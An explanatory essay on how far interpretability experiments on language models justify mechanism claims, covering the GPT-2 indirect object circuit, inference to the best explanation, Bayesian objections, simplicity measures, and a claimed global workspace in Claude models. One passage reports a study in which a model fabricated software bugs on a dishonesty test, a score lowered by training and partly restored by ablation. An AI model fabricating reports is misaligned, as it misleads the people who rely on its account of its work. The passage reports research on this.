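# Whether explanatory virtues justify inferring mechanisms from interpretability evidence

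## What interpretability experiments show and what is inferred from them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Developers design a network's training process, but they do not write the procedures that the trained network follows. Training sets the network's weights, which are many billions of numbers in a large model, and any procedures it follows are contained in those weights. Researchers measure and alter what happens inside the network, and use the results to try to work out how it does a particular task, such as adding two numbers or choosing the right name in a sentence.

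Interpretability researchers usually end up making a claim about a mechanism. Philosophers of science use this word for a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers are looking for the same kind of thing. A mechanism claim about a network is then the claim that named parts of it, organised in a stated way, produce a stated behaviour. Most experiments test only part of that claim.

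### Looking inside a network

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. To compute these scores, each of the model's twelve layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, at each token position. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with the input, so the activations at the word "Mary" differ from one sentence to the next. Each layer adds its results to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

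An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one (how strongly it "attends" to each), then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the residual stream. For example, a head that attends from the end of a sentence back to "Mary" can raise the logit of "Mary". GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each layer. Its other main components, the MLPs, transform the information at each position without moving it between positions.

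A feature is a property that a network represents, such as *red* or *vertical edge* in an image classifier. Early researchers looked for features in single neurons. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so most researchers now look for directions in the space of activations, each a particular combination of many neurons. Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" is used for both the internal direction and the thing it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher can find the direction and still be wrong about what it stands for.

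Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a way to find such directions without choosing the concepts in advance. Researchers train a small two-layer network to rewrite an activation vector $a$ as a sum $\hat{a}$ of a few items from a large dictionary of directions, by minimising

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $z$ lists how strongly each dictionary item is active and $\lambda$ sets the price of using many at once. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, mention one dictionary item that did better than a dataset's official labels on a standard language test. They also report what the rewriting loses. When researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million items into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as a model with a tenth of its training compute.

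Researchers use a probe to look for where a network encodes a chosen concept. They label inputs by hand, for instance as positive or negative in sentiment, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the label.

Unlike probes and sparse autoencoders, ablation and patching change the network's computation. Ablating a component means deleting its activation or replacing it with something uninformative, such as its average. Patching a component means replacing its activation with one from another input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher runs a model on "the capital of France is", swaps in activations from "the capital of Italy is", and checks whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". Components whose swapped activations change the answer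 carry information that differs between the prompts. Researchers learn nothing from the swap about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

### The indirect object circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, on some researcher's account, carries out a task. One of the most detailed comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like this one:

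> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from fifteen templates and scored the model by logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of sparse features on the same task, reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the model on the study's own prompts, so even the behaviour to be explained depends somewhat on prompts and scoring.

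A person could do the task by finding all the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and saying the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads do roughly this. They sort them into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
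| Induction | 4 | Do the same by another route, through the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Movers are out of action |

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with a refinement they call path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they reran the ordinary sentence with one head's activation taken from the altered version and every other head held at its ordinary value. Because the other heads could not change, the drop in the logit difference measured that head's direct effect on the output. They then applied the same procedure to the inputs of the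 heads they had found, to locate the heads upstream.

The ablation replaced an activation with its average over sentences that share the template but contain three unrelated names. This average preserves information about the grammar but removes the information that one name occurs twice. Setting activations to zero gave noisy results, probably because later components rely on the usual average.

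Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a good circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when the researcher ablates every head outside $C$.

Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small, so that the circuit alone performs about as well as the model. The gap was 0.46, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness requires that, for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

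$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. The researcher removes the same heads from the circuit and from the model. If the model copes better, it has resources that the circuit leaves out.

Minimality requires that every component $v$ of the circuit earns its place. For each $v$ there must be some set $K$ of other components such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

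is large, so that removing $v$ makes a difference once $K$ has gone.

The circuit's results were mixed. Wang and colleagues could not test every subset for completeness. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for subsets with large gaps found some as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Every component mattered in the minimality test, though the effect of some was barely 1% of that difference. Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder circuit with no Backup or Negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so judging by faithfulness alone would favor it. But it did much worse than the full circuit on the easier completeness tests and about as badly on the search.

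### Five claims and the evidence for each

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on neuroscience, where researchers faced the question of how much of a mechanism their results established decades earlier. The paper distinguishes five claims that are easily confused: that information is present in the network, that the network uses it, that a particular component is causally relevant to the behaviour, that this component plays a specific role, and that the roles are organised in a specific way. Each claim needs its own evidence, and Hu and colleagues expect researchers to revisit earlier claims as later results come in.

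Some of the evidence for the indirect object circuit comes from observing the model without intervening on it, and shows only that information is present. The Name Mover heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. Across 500 sentences, the more a head attends to a name, the more strongly its output points towards that name (the correlation exceeds 0.81). Hu and colleagues give reasons not to infer more than the presence of information from such findings. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people actually categorise, and language models carry grammatical information that their training task did not require.

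To show that a network uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information and measure the effect downstream. Wang and colleagues did this with the S-Inhibition heads, whose output signals which name occurs twice and where it first occurred. When they patched in outputs from sentences with the positions of the two names swapped, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. When they kept the position and randomised the name, the difference fell only to 2.45. Later parts of the model use both signals but depend more on position. This is good evidence, and more specific than most, because changing each signal separately had different effects.

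Path patching results are evidence about whether particular components are causally relevant. Patching any one of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (Wang and colleagues' labels, which give layer and head number) sharply lowers the logit difference. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a patch to head 9.6 as a worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that the result justifies saying that intervening on the head changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not calling the head *the* mechanism, since other routes may exist, or expecting the same effect on every similar prompt.

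When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover heads, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the Backup heads took over. A researcher who relied on that ablation would have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, while permanent damage to the region causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. The result of an intervention therefore reflects both the component's role and the rest of the system's reaction. Patching can also overstate a component's role. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites a demonstration that a patch can reproduce an output through components that are dormant in the normal run, so it may not show the mechanism that the unmodified model uses. According to *Size-Matched Nulls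 Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), results also vary with the replacement value, the output metric and the reference inputs, which researchers often leave unstated.

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality also support causal relevance, but for a set of heads instead of one. This support does not extend to the whole mechanism, because $F$ depends only on which heads the researcher leaves intact. Its values would be the same if someone relabelled the seven classes and described their functions differently, or drew different arrows between them.

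The evidence for a head's role is strongest for the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues took names from many sentences, passed each through a head's weights as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether that name was among the five top-scoring outputs. It was in over 95% of cases for the Name Movers, against under 20% for an average head, so "copies names" is a well-supported description. The evidence for the Induction heads is weaker. Earlier researchers had described such heads as completing repeated patterns by raising the logit of B after A B … A. Two of the four heads here do this on random tokens. In the indirect object circuit, however, they are supposed to supply a position signal, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. They also left out some checks on the Duplicate Token heads for lack of time. The roles assigned to these two classes rest partly on their resemblance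 to heads that were already understood.

Inferring how a mechanism's parts are organised requires still more evidence. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with mice that must hold a planned movement in mind during a delay. Both hemispheres of a motor area show preparatory activity, which might be local to each, duplicated across the two, or dependent on the link between them. When experimenters silenced one hemisphere, its activity was disturbed only briefly. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. This difference suggested that the two halves are partly redundant and that each can restore the other.

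Wang and colleagues have some evidence for how their circuit is organised. When they patched the path from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers, the Name Movers attended more to "John". Altering the position signal further upstream, in the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, reproduced at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition heads, whereas changing the names but keeping the positions reproduced less than 8%. So those connections look real. They also predicted that if the model relies on spotting a repeated name, a sentence that repeats "Mary" too should confuse it. On such sentences, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. This result gives their account some support, though any arrangement of parts that relied on repetition would fail on the same sentences. Their account also doesn't explain what the MLPs do. Ablating all of them after the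 first layer drives the logit difference to −1.1, so the organisation includes parts to which nobody has given a role.

Combining different experiments can strengthen the case for a circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, counts the evidence as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. But each result still needs assumptions before it supports a claim about roles or organisation. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three behind patching: that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a dormant one, and that the metric captures the property of interest. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating such assumptions. The sample is small and hand-picked, and the criticism is somewhat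 unfair to Wang and colleagues, who tested completeness and reported the failure. The general point that "validation is not identification" still holds, because a circuit can score well on every test without the tests ruling out alternatives.

Researchers make claims stronger than their experiments support. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that between 47% and 54% could be read as asserting more than the method behind them can establish. The figure is rough because language models coded the claims and agreed with one another only moderately, and Joshi and colleagues blame loose terminology more than bad findings. Still, people want interpretability to produce statements like "these heads find the repeated name and suppress it" rather than "ablating these heads changes the score". The additional content in such statements can be wrong, since later work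 has corrected parts of the indirect object circuit and more than one circuit can fit a single behaviour. A researcher who believes the stronger claim when the experiments leave it open therefore needs some further justification.

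## Inference to the best explanation and what makes a property a virtue

A natural justification for the stronger claim is that it explains the results better than any alternative. Gilbert Harman named this form of reasoning "inference to the best explanation" in a 1965 paper. In one of his examples, a detective concludes from the evidence that the butler did it, because no other account of the facts is plausible or simple enough to accept. Harman suggested that the better explanation is the one that is simpler, more plausible, less ad hoc and explains more, but he did not explain these criteria further.

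Peter Lipton gave a much fuller defence in his book *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991, revised in 2004). He pointed out that people only compare explanations they have thought of and take seriously, and he required the winner to be good enough in its own right. Written out with the assumptions it needs, the argument is:

1. The experiments gave certain results.
2. The hypothesis, if true, would explain those results well.
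3. None of the rivals that researchers have considered would explain them as well.
4. The true explanation is probably among those that researchers have considered.
5. Among those, a better explanation is more likely to be true.
6. So the hypothesis is probably true.

Harman's paper contains the first three steps and the conclusion. Most of the philosophical dispute is about steps 4 and 5.

For the indirect object circuit, the results come from Wang and colleagues' patching experiments and their test with sentences that repeat both names. The hypothesis is that the heads find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one, which would lead us to expect these results. Wang and colleagues considered a rival circuit without the Backup and Negative heads, and they tested whether the signal carries the name or its position. They did not describe a rival in which the MLPs perform part of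 the computation, although ablating the later MLPs ruins the model's performance. Their account is therefore better than the few rivals they considered, but the MLP result is a specific reason to worry that the true explanation is not among the hypotheses they compared.

### Understanding and truth

Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation, the one most probably true, from the loveliest, the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power" is very likely but explains almost nothing. A conspiracy theory, by contrast, would explain a great deal if it were true, but is usually false. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, suggest that conspiracy theorists care too much about how well a story ties facts together and too little about its simplicity.

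Neural networks are an extreme case, because a likeliest explanation of any output is always available. It is the complete record of the network's computation on that input, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the straightforward explanation. This record is accurate, causal and certainly true, but it is as complicated as the network itself, and they conclude that it is not a good explanation.

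Inference to the best explanation would be useless advice if it only told people to believe the likeliest explanation, since they want to know which one that is. Lipton proposed that people can use an explanation's loveliness, meaning how much it would help them understand, to estimate how likely it is, and that they do so in practice. He took seriously the objections that loveliness may depend on the audience and that the loveliest explanations may not be true of our world.

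His most convincing argument for the link concerns causes. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna, asked why women in one maternity ward died of childbed fever more often than women in the next. A good answer had to cite a difference between the wards, and looking for such a difference is also a good way to find a cause. In a patching experiment, the researcher similarly asks why the model answers "Paris" rather than "Rome" and changes only what differs between the prompts. This supports the claim that a component is causally relevant. But when researchers choose between two accounts of a component's role because one is simpler or more general, they aren't citing a difference isolated by an experiment, so they need another reason to think that loveliness indicates truth.

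### A list of virtues for interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to identify which standards interpretability researchers should use for judging explanations. They were responding to a case in which two groups gave apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same networks. They distinguish explanatory virtues, which are properties that indicate truth, from explanatory values, which are properties that researchers happen to prize. If two explanations are otherwise alike, the one with more of a virtue is more likely to be true.

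People can value a property in explanations even if it is not a virtue. In an experiment that Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe, people had to explain why a woman painted her nails in the shower. They tended to prefer "she is afraid of spilling polish on her antique rug" to a diagnosis of obsessive-compulsive disorder, which would also predict many behaviours that nobody had observed. They valued having fewer unobserved consequences, but this property is a virtue only if explanations that have it are true more often.

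Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw their list of virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They take accuracy (how probable the explanation makes the data), precision (how narrowly it concentrates its predictions) and prior probability from the Bayesian tradition. They also ask how well an explanation accounts for observations both individually and together. Consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness come from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, and they define fruitfulness as success on data that nobody had when the explanation was devised. Falsifiability and being hard to vary come from a tradition that runs from Karl Popper to the physicist David Deutsch. The requirement that an explanation appeal to general laws comes from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's account of explanation.

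"Hard to vary" has a formal definition. An explanation $E$ of data $x$ is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. No small edit to the explanation improves the fit by more than it costs in added complexity. Deutsch's example is the Greek myth that winter comes when the goddess Demeter misses her daughter. One could change the gods and keep the predictions, whereas the tilt of the Earth's axis has no such replaceable parts. Because the maximum is local, though, an explanation can pass this test while a completely different one does better.

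Ayonrinde and Jaburi then ask which virtues four interpretability methods take into account:

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering inputs or activations | Testable, and as simple as the researcher likes | Gives no causal mechanism; often inaccurate for complex models |
| Sparse autoencoders | Testable on new data; reward accuracy and some form of simplicity; one dictionary serves many activations | Easy to vary, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary and some features barely affect the output |
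| Circuits | Causal and testable; reward faithfulness under interventions | Treat each task separately; few general laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity directly | Nobody yet knows how to apply them to much larger models |

Compact proofs are a way to evaluate explanations that come from elsewhere. A researcher turns an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. A good explanation gives a high figure with a short computation.

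These ratings assess whether a method rewards a virtue, so a good rating does not make any particular circuit more probable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also do not test whether the better-rated methods give true explanations more often.

They argue for a set of definitions and for the claim that researchers neglect simplicity, unification and general laws. They assume that the listed properties indicate truth. Their definition of "virtue" requires this, and they refer readers to Samuel Schindler's *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018) for the argument that the properties meet the definition. Schindler defends the assumption using the history of the natural sciences. Even if he is right about those sciences, someone would still have to show that the result carries over to networks, where training can leave behind untidy structures such as eight Backup heads.

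Not all the traditions on the list support the premise either. Kuhn called his criteria values and doubted that choosing theories by them brings scientists closer to the truth. Popper held that theories which rule out more are less probable to begin with. Wojtowicz and DeDeo, whose definition of precision Ayonrinde and Jaburi use, say that people may reasonably see precise predictions as a virtue or a vice. They point to a statistical principle that favours the explanation that assumes least. Precision makes an explanation easier to refute, which is a good reason to test it first but a poor reason to believe it before the test.

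### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen argued in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that even if the virtues indicate truth, the inference would still fail, because the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. Believing a hypothesis means thinking it more likely true than false, and comparing it with known rivals does not establish that.

Suppose researchers have three explanations for a behaviour, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 given all the evidence. Explanations that nobody has thought of share the remaining 0.60. The best of the three is two and a half times as probable as the second, but even if the researchers rank them correctly, it has a 0.75 probability of being false. If they assume that one of the three must be true, they will give the best one a probability of 0.25/0.40, or 0.625, and believe it.

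If an experiment refutes both known rivals, and the unknown explanations predict its result as well as the leader does, the leader's probability rises only from 0.25 to 0.25/0.85, or about 0.29. If the three known explanations instead keep their relative probabilities, the leader has 0.625 of their combined probability. It then passes 0.5 only when the researcher is more than 80% sure that the true explanation is on the list, because 0.625 × 0.80 = 0.50.

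Lipton argued in a 1993 paper that the two claims in van Fraassen's objection conflict. Van Fraassen grants that scientists can rank explanations reliably but denies that they have any reason to expect the true one to be among those they consider. Lipton replied that scientists rank explanations using background theories, so the ranking is reliable only if those theories are mostly true. Scientists chose those theories by the same method, so the true theory must often have been among the ones they considered. Lipton also noted that scientists can compare a theory with its negation, and one of the two must be true.

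Comparing a hypothesis with its negation does not help much with circuits. No definite experimental prediction follows from "these heads do not detect the repeated name" until someone says what the heads do instead. The argument from background theories is better, though it works better for some background beliefs than for others. Researchers know for certain that attention heads move information between positions, because developers wrote the architecture that way. But they believe that features are directions in activation space largely because this explains their results well, and anyone who doubts that kind of inference will doubt this instance too.

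### Explanation and Bayesian updating

Van Fraassen also argued that inference to the best explanation conflicts with Bayesian updating. On the Bayesian view, when a person learns some evidence, their new probability for a hypothesis should equal the probability they previously gave it conditional on that evidence. If they raise this probability further because the hypothesis has explanatory virtues, they can end up accepting a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

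For example, a researcher thinks that an experiment has a 50% chance of a positive result, and that a positive result would make a mechanism claim 60% probable. She also plans to add ten percentage points after a positive result, because the claim would explain it so well. A bookmaker who knows her plan pays her 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and they agree to cancel the sale if the result is negative. He also gets her to bet 5 cents at even odds on a positive result. Both deals are fair by her estimates. If the result is positive, she wins 5 cents but then willingly buys the ticket back for 70 cents, 10 more than she sold it for. If the result is negative, the sale is canceled and she loses her 5-cent bet. She loses 5 cents either way.

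She can avoid the loss by dropping the bonus, but explanatory virtue then seems to play no part in her inference. Lipton answered that it helps people do the Bayesian calculation. They find it hard to say how probable a hypothesis makes some result, and they can estimate this by asking how well the hypothesis would explain the result. Leah Henderson argued in "Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation" (2014) that someone who sets their probabilities on independent grounds will favour better explanations anyway.

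Wojtowicz and DeDeo share Henderson's view and try to show where the virtues appear in the calculation. For a hypothesis $H$ and observations $x = x_1, \dots, x_n$, they write

$$\log P(H \mid x) = \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid H) + \log \frac{P(x \mid H)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid H)} + \sum_j \log T_j(H) + \log \pi(H) + c.$$

The first term is descriptiveness, which measures how well the hypothesis predicts each observation separately. The second is co-explanation, which measures how much better it predicts them together than separately. The $T_j$ are properties that do not depend on the data, such as simplicity, and $\pi$ is the prior probability that comes from the context.

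Two explanations might each give a probability of 0.5 to each of two experimental results. One treats the results as independent, so it gives the pair a probability of 0.25. The other traces both to the same signal in the network and gives the pair a probability of 0.45. The second explanation makes the pair 1.8 times as probable because it connects the results, so there is no need to add a separate bonus for that connection.

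This is a good reply to van Fraassen's argument about betting, since the virtues are now parts of the probability rather than additions to it. But it doesn't show that every virtue on the list indicates truth. Co-explanation raises the probability of a hypothesis by the ordinary rules. Simplicity enters through $T_j$, for which Wojtowicz and DeDeo allow any function that measures how straightforward an explanation is. The equation shows how simplicity would count if simpler explanations were more probable at the outset, but not whether they are.

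The reply doesn't solve the bad lot problem either. The constant $c$ is the same for every hypothesis, so Wojtowicz and DeDeo leave it out when they compare explanations. But its value depends on how well all possible explanations predict the data, including those nobody has thought of. Without knowing $c$, researchers can rank their candidates but cannot say how probable the best one is. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that Bayesian updating needs a separate rule for when to accept an explanation, such as choosing the most probable. That rule selects an explanation that is probably false from the three known ones in the earlier example.

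### How a method limits the rivals

In most sciences, the list of rival explanations depends on what researchers think of. In interpretability, it also depends on the method, because each method can return only one form of explanation.

A sparse autoencoder always returns a sum of a few dictionary items, so it will approximate information this way even if the network stores it in another form. Researchers then choose among dictionaries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a variant that scores dictionaries by the length of the description they give rather than by the number of active items. The variant helps researchers choose a dictionary size and avoid splitting one feature into many, but every candidate explanation is still a dictionary.

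Circuit searches find only the kind of unit that researchers patch, which for Wang and colleagues was the attention head. Causal abstraction, a formal version of circuit analysis, requires the researcher to divide the network's variables into separate groups and match each group to one variable in a simpler model. Such an explanation can't properly include a neuron that serves two of the simpler model's variables unless the researcher first redescribes the network in other coordinates.

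Compact proofs are useful here because they can be used to evaluate any causal explanation against the network's actual performance as well as against rival explanations. If every candidate gives only a weak guarantee, they may all be bad. A strong guarantee is less informative on this point, because another explanation might support an equally strong one.

### A global workspace in language models

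*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), a paper from Anthropic, makes a much broader claim than one about a single circuit. It argues that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models have a functional analogue of a global workspace. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all these processes can use it, and this is the information a person can report and reason with.

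Gurnee and colleagues searched for such information with what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer and each token in the vocabulary, the lens gives a direction in activation space. Moving the activation along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, then or later, on average over a thousand prompts. Their "J-space" consists of the activations that can be formed by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

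They chose the directions only for their connection to what the model might say, and then found several other signatures of a workspace:

- The J-space carries intermediate steps of reasoning. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded on 70% of two-step prompts.
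- Many tasks can use the same content. Swapping "France" for "China" changes the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 192 swaps of this general kind, 76 succeeded.
- Instructions affect it. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared.
- Routine processing does not need it. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", the model names Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in the passage's language, but it continues the passage in fluent Spanish.

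The paper also reports structural evidence. The J-space has meaningful content mainly in the middle layers and accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations. Later MLPs amplify its directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones.

They infer a mechanism in which many parts of the model write to and read from a small, privileged set of representations. They do not claim to have found the separate specialised processors or recurrent loops that the theory describes in the brain.

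Gurnee and colleagues tested some rival explanations well, and their results are strong evidence that the J-space carries intermediate steps in these tasks. One rival is that the "spider" direction contains a little of "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. Swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should then take effect at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate concept takes effect about 17% earlier. Another rival is that the rest of the activation causes the change. To test this, they split their representations of intermediate concepts into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when they also held the relevant J-space content fixed.

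Whether it is a workspace is less clear. The lens selects directions that strongly affect the output on average, and one would expect later layers to amplify such directions more than random ones. Some of the structural evidence may therefore result from how the researchers chose the directions. The Spanish example is evidence that this selection doesn't explain the whole finding, because directions that simply influenced everything should have disturbed the continuation too.

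It is also unclear why the lens finds almost nothing in the early layers. Either those layers contain nothing the model could report, or the lens cannot read them. To look for evidence that does not depend on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it jumped to one country or the other. Global workspace theory predicts such a jump, called ignition. But Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work that found sharp boundaries in the middle layers when researchers varied the input gradually, and a network could have those boundaries without having a workspace.

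The lens also restricts which explanations can be considered. It returns a list of single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. Nor can the list show whether the model has connected "spider" with "legs" or merely has both active. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge these limits and think the model's workspace may be organised in ways the lens cannot detect. If so, they could not have reached the true explanation with the lens alone.

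Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, found the parallels impressive. Their commentary with colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also lists differences. The model has no dedicated workspace neurons and largely lacks self-sustaining recurrent activity. Its capacity of about 25 concepts also looked large beside the three or four items of human working memory, though later tests with lists of unrelated words suggested a figure closer to six. The commentary treats the missing neurons as an implementation detail, which is reasonable if the claim is about function, but the hypothesis becomes easier to vary with each feature it can do without.

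A successful prediction partly answers this worry. If models reason with representations of things they might say, training a model on what it would say when asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when it isn't asked to reflect. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give reflections based on ethical principles. Its dishonesty score on a test about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the ethics-related directions from its J-space, the score rose back to 0.22. On a second test, removing them reversed only part of the improvement. These results support a link between what a model is disposed to say and how it behaves, though the link could exist without a common workspace that broadcasts to the rest of the model.

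In the commentary, Dehaene and colleagues agree that the findings are also compatible with rival theories of conscious processing, including higher-order thought and attention schema theories, but add that these theories give fewer concrete guidelines about what to look for. The workspace hypothesis has an advantage over these rivals partly because nobody has worked out their predictions in the same detail.

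## Simplicity as a reason to believe a mechanism

Simplicity supports a mechanism claim only if researchers have reason to expect simpler mechanisms. Simplicity also needs a clear definition, but the measures interpretability researchers use can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Three measures of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits. Conciseness is its description length, the number of bits needed to state it in an agreed code. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation.

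Parsimony is easy to calculate but depends on what counts as an entity. The indirect object circuit has seven parts if one counts classes of heads, 26 if one counts heads, and about five million if one counts weights. Description length assigns more bits to complicated parts than to simple ones, but how many bits depends on the code. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so researchers who want that seemingly more objective measure have to use the shortest program they know of.

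Sparse autoencoders provide a clear case of disagreement between the first two measures. The usual training penalty favours dictionaries that use few items at once, which is a form of parsimony. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, replaced it with description length. They imagine sending a network's activations to someone who already has the dictionary. For each token, the sender has to say which items are active and how strongly. If $L_0$ items out of $D$ are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, the message needs at most about

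$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. An autoencoder that uses fewer items typically needs a larger dictionary to be equally accurate, so it takes more bits to identify each item. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three ways of describing GPT-2's activations, with $B = 7$:

| Description | Active items | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw activations | 768 | None needed | 5,376 |
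| A published sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One item for every possible 128-token text | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 13,993 as reported; 2,006 by the formula |

The reported figure in the last row looks like a mistake. Ayonrinde and colleagues seem to have multiplied the 1,999 bits needed to identify the item by the 7 bits for its strength, instead of adding them. The autoencoder still has the shortest description, though by less than they thought, and it has the advantage of being allowed to lose 7% of the variation in the activations. If we chose by sparsity alone, we would pick the last row, which is just a list of every possible input. The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. This is reasonable for 25,000 items used across a huge number of tokens, but it makes the last row's description look far shorter than it is.

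Sparsity can also reward unnecessary features. Suppose the activations contain two independent features, A and B, each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary with one item for each has 0.2 active items per input on average. A dictionary with separate items for "A only", "B only" and "both" reconstructs the same activations with 0.19, because one item is enough when both features are present. Sparsity always prefers this second dictionary. With an efficient code, an item that is active with probability $p$ costs

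$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input, so the first dictionary costs 0.938 bits and the second 0.954. Description length therefore prefers the first. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, though, the cost of the second falls to 0.685 bits, and both measures prefer it.

The measures also disagree about hierarchies. Suppose a fifth of inputs concern animals and half of those concern birds. A dictionary can have separate items for "bird" and "other animal", or an "animal" item with an optional "bird" item beneath it. The hierarchy takes 0.92 bits per input instead of 0.94, but it averages 0.3 active items per input instead of 0.2, and sparsity never favours a hierarchy of this kind.

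In their one experiment, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The dictionary items in the sparsest autoencoder resembled whole digits, while those in the least sparse were small fragments. The items in the autoencoder with the shortest description looked like pen strokes, which many digits could share.

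Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the new measure solved the problems of unwanted feature splitting, choosing a dictionary size, and lacking a unique explanation. Their evidence is weaker than this claim requires. The splitting result is a calculation for two idealised features. The strokes came from images and the experiment involved no network, so it could not show whether a network uses them.

A more basic problem is that the shorter dictionary may not match the units the model uses. In the example of A and B, the two dictionaries reconstruct identical activations, and which is shorter depends on how often the features occur together in the data. But a later layer might respond specially to the combination even if it is rare, which would make "both" a real unit of the mechanism. To find out, a researcher would have to intervene on the combination and measure the effect downstream.

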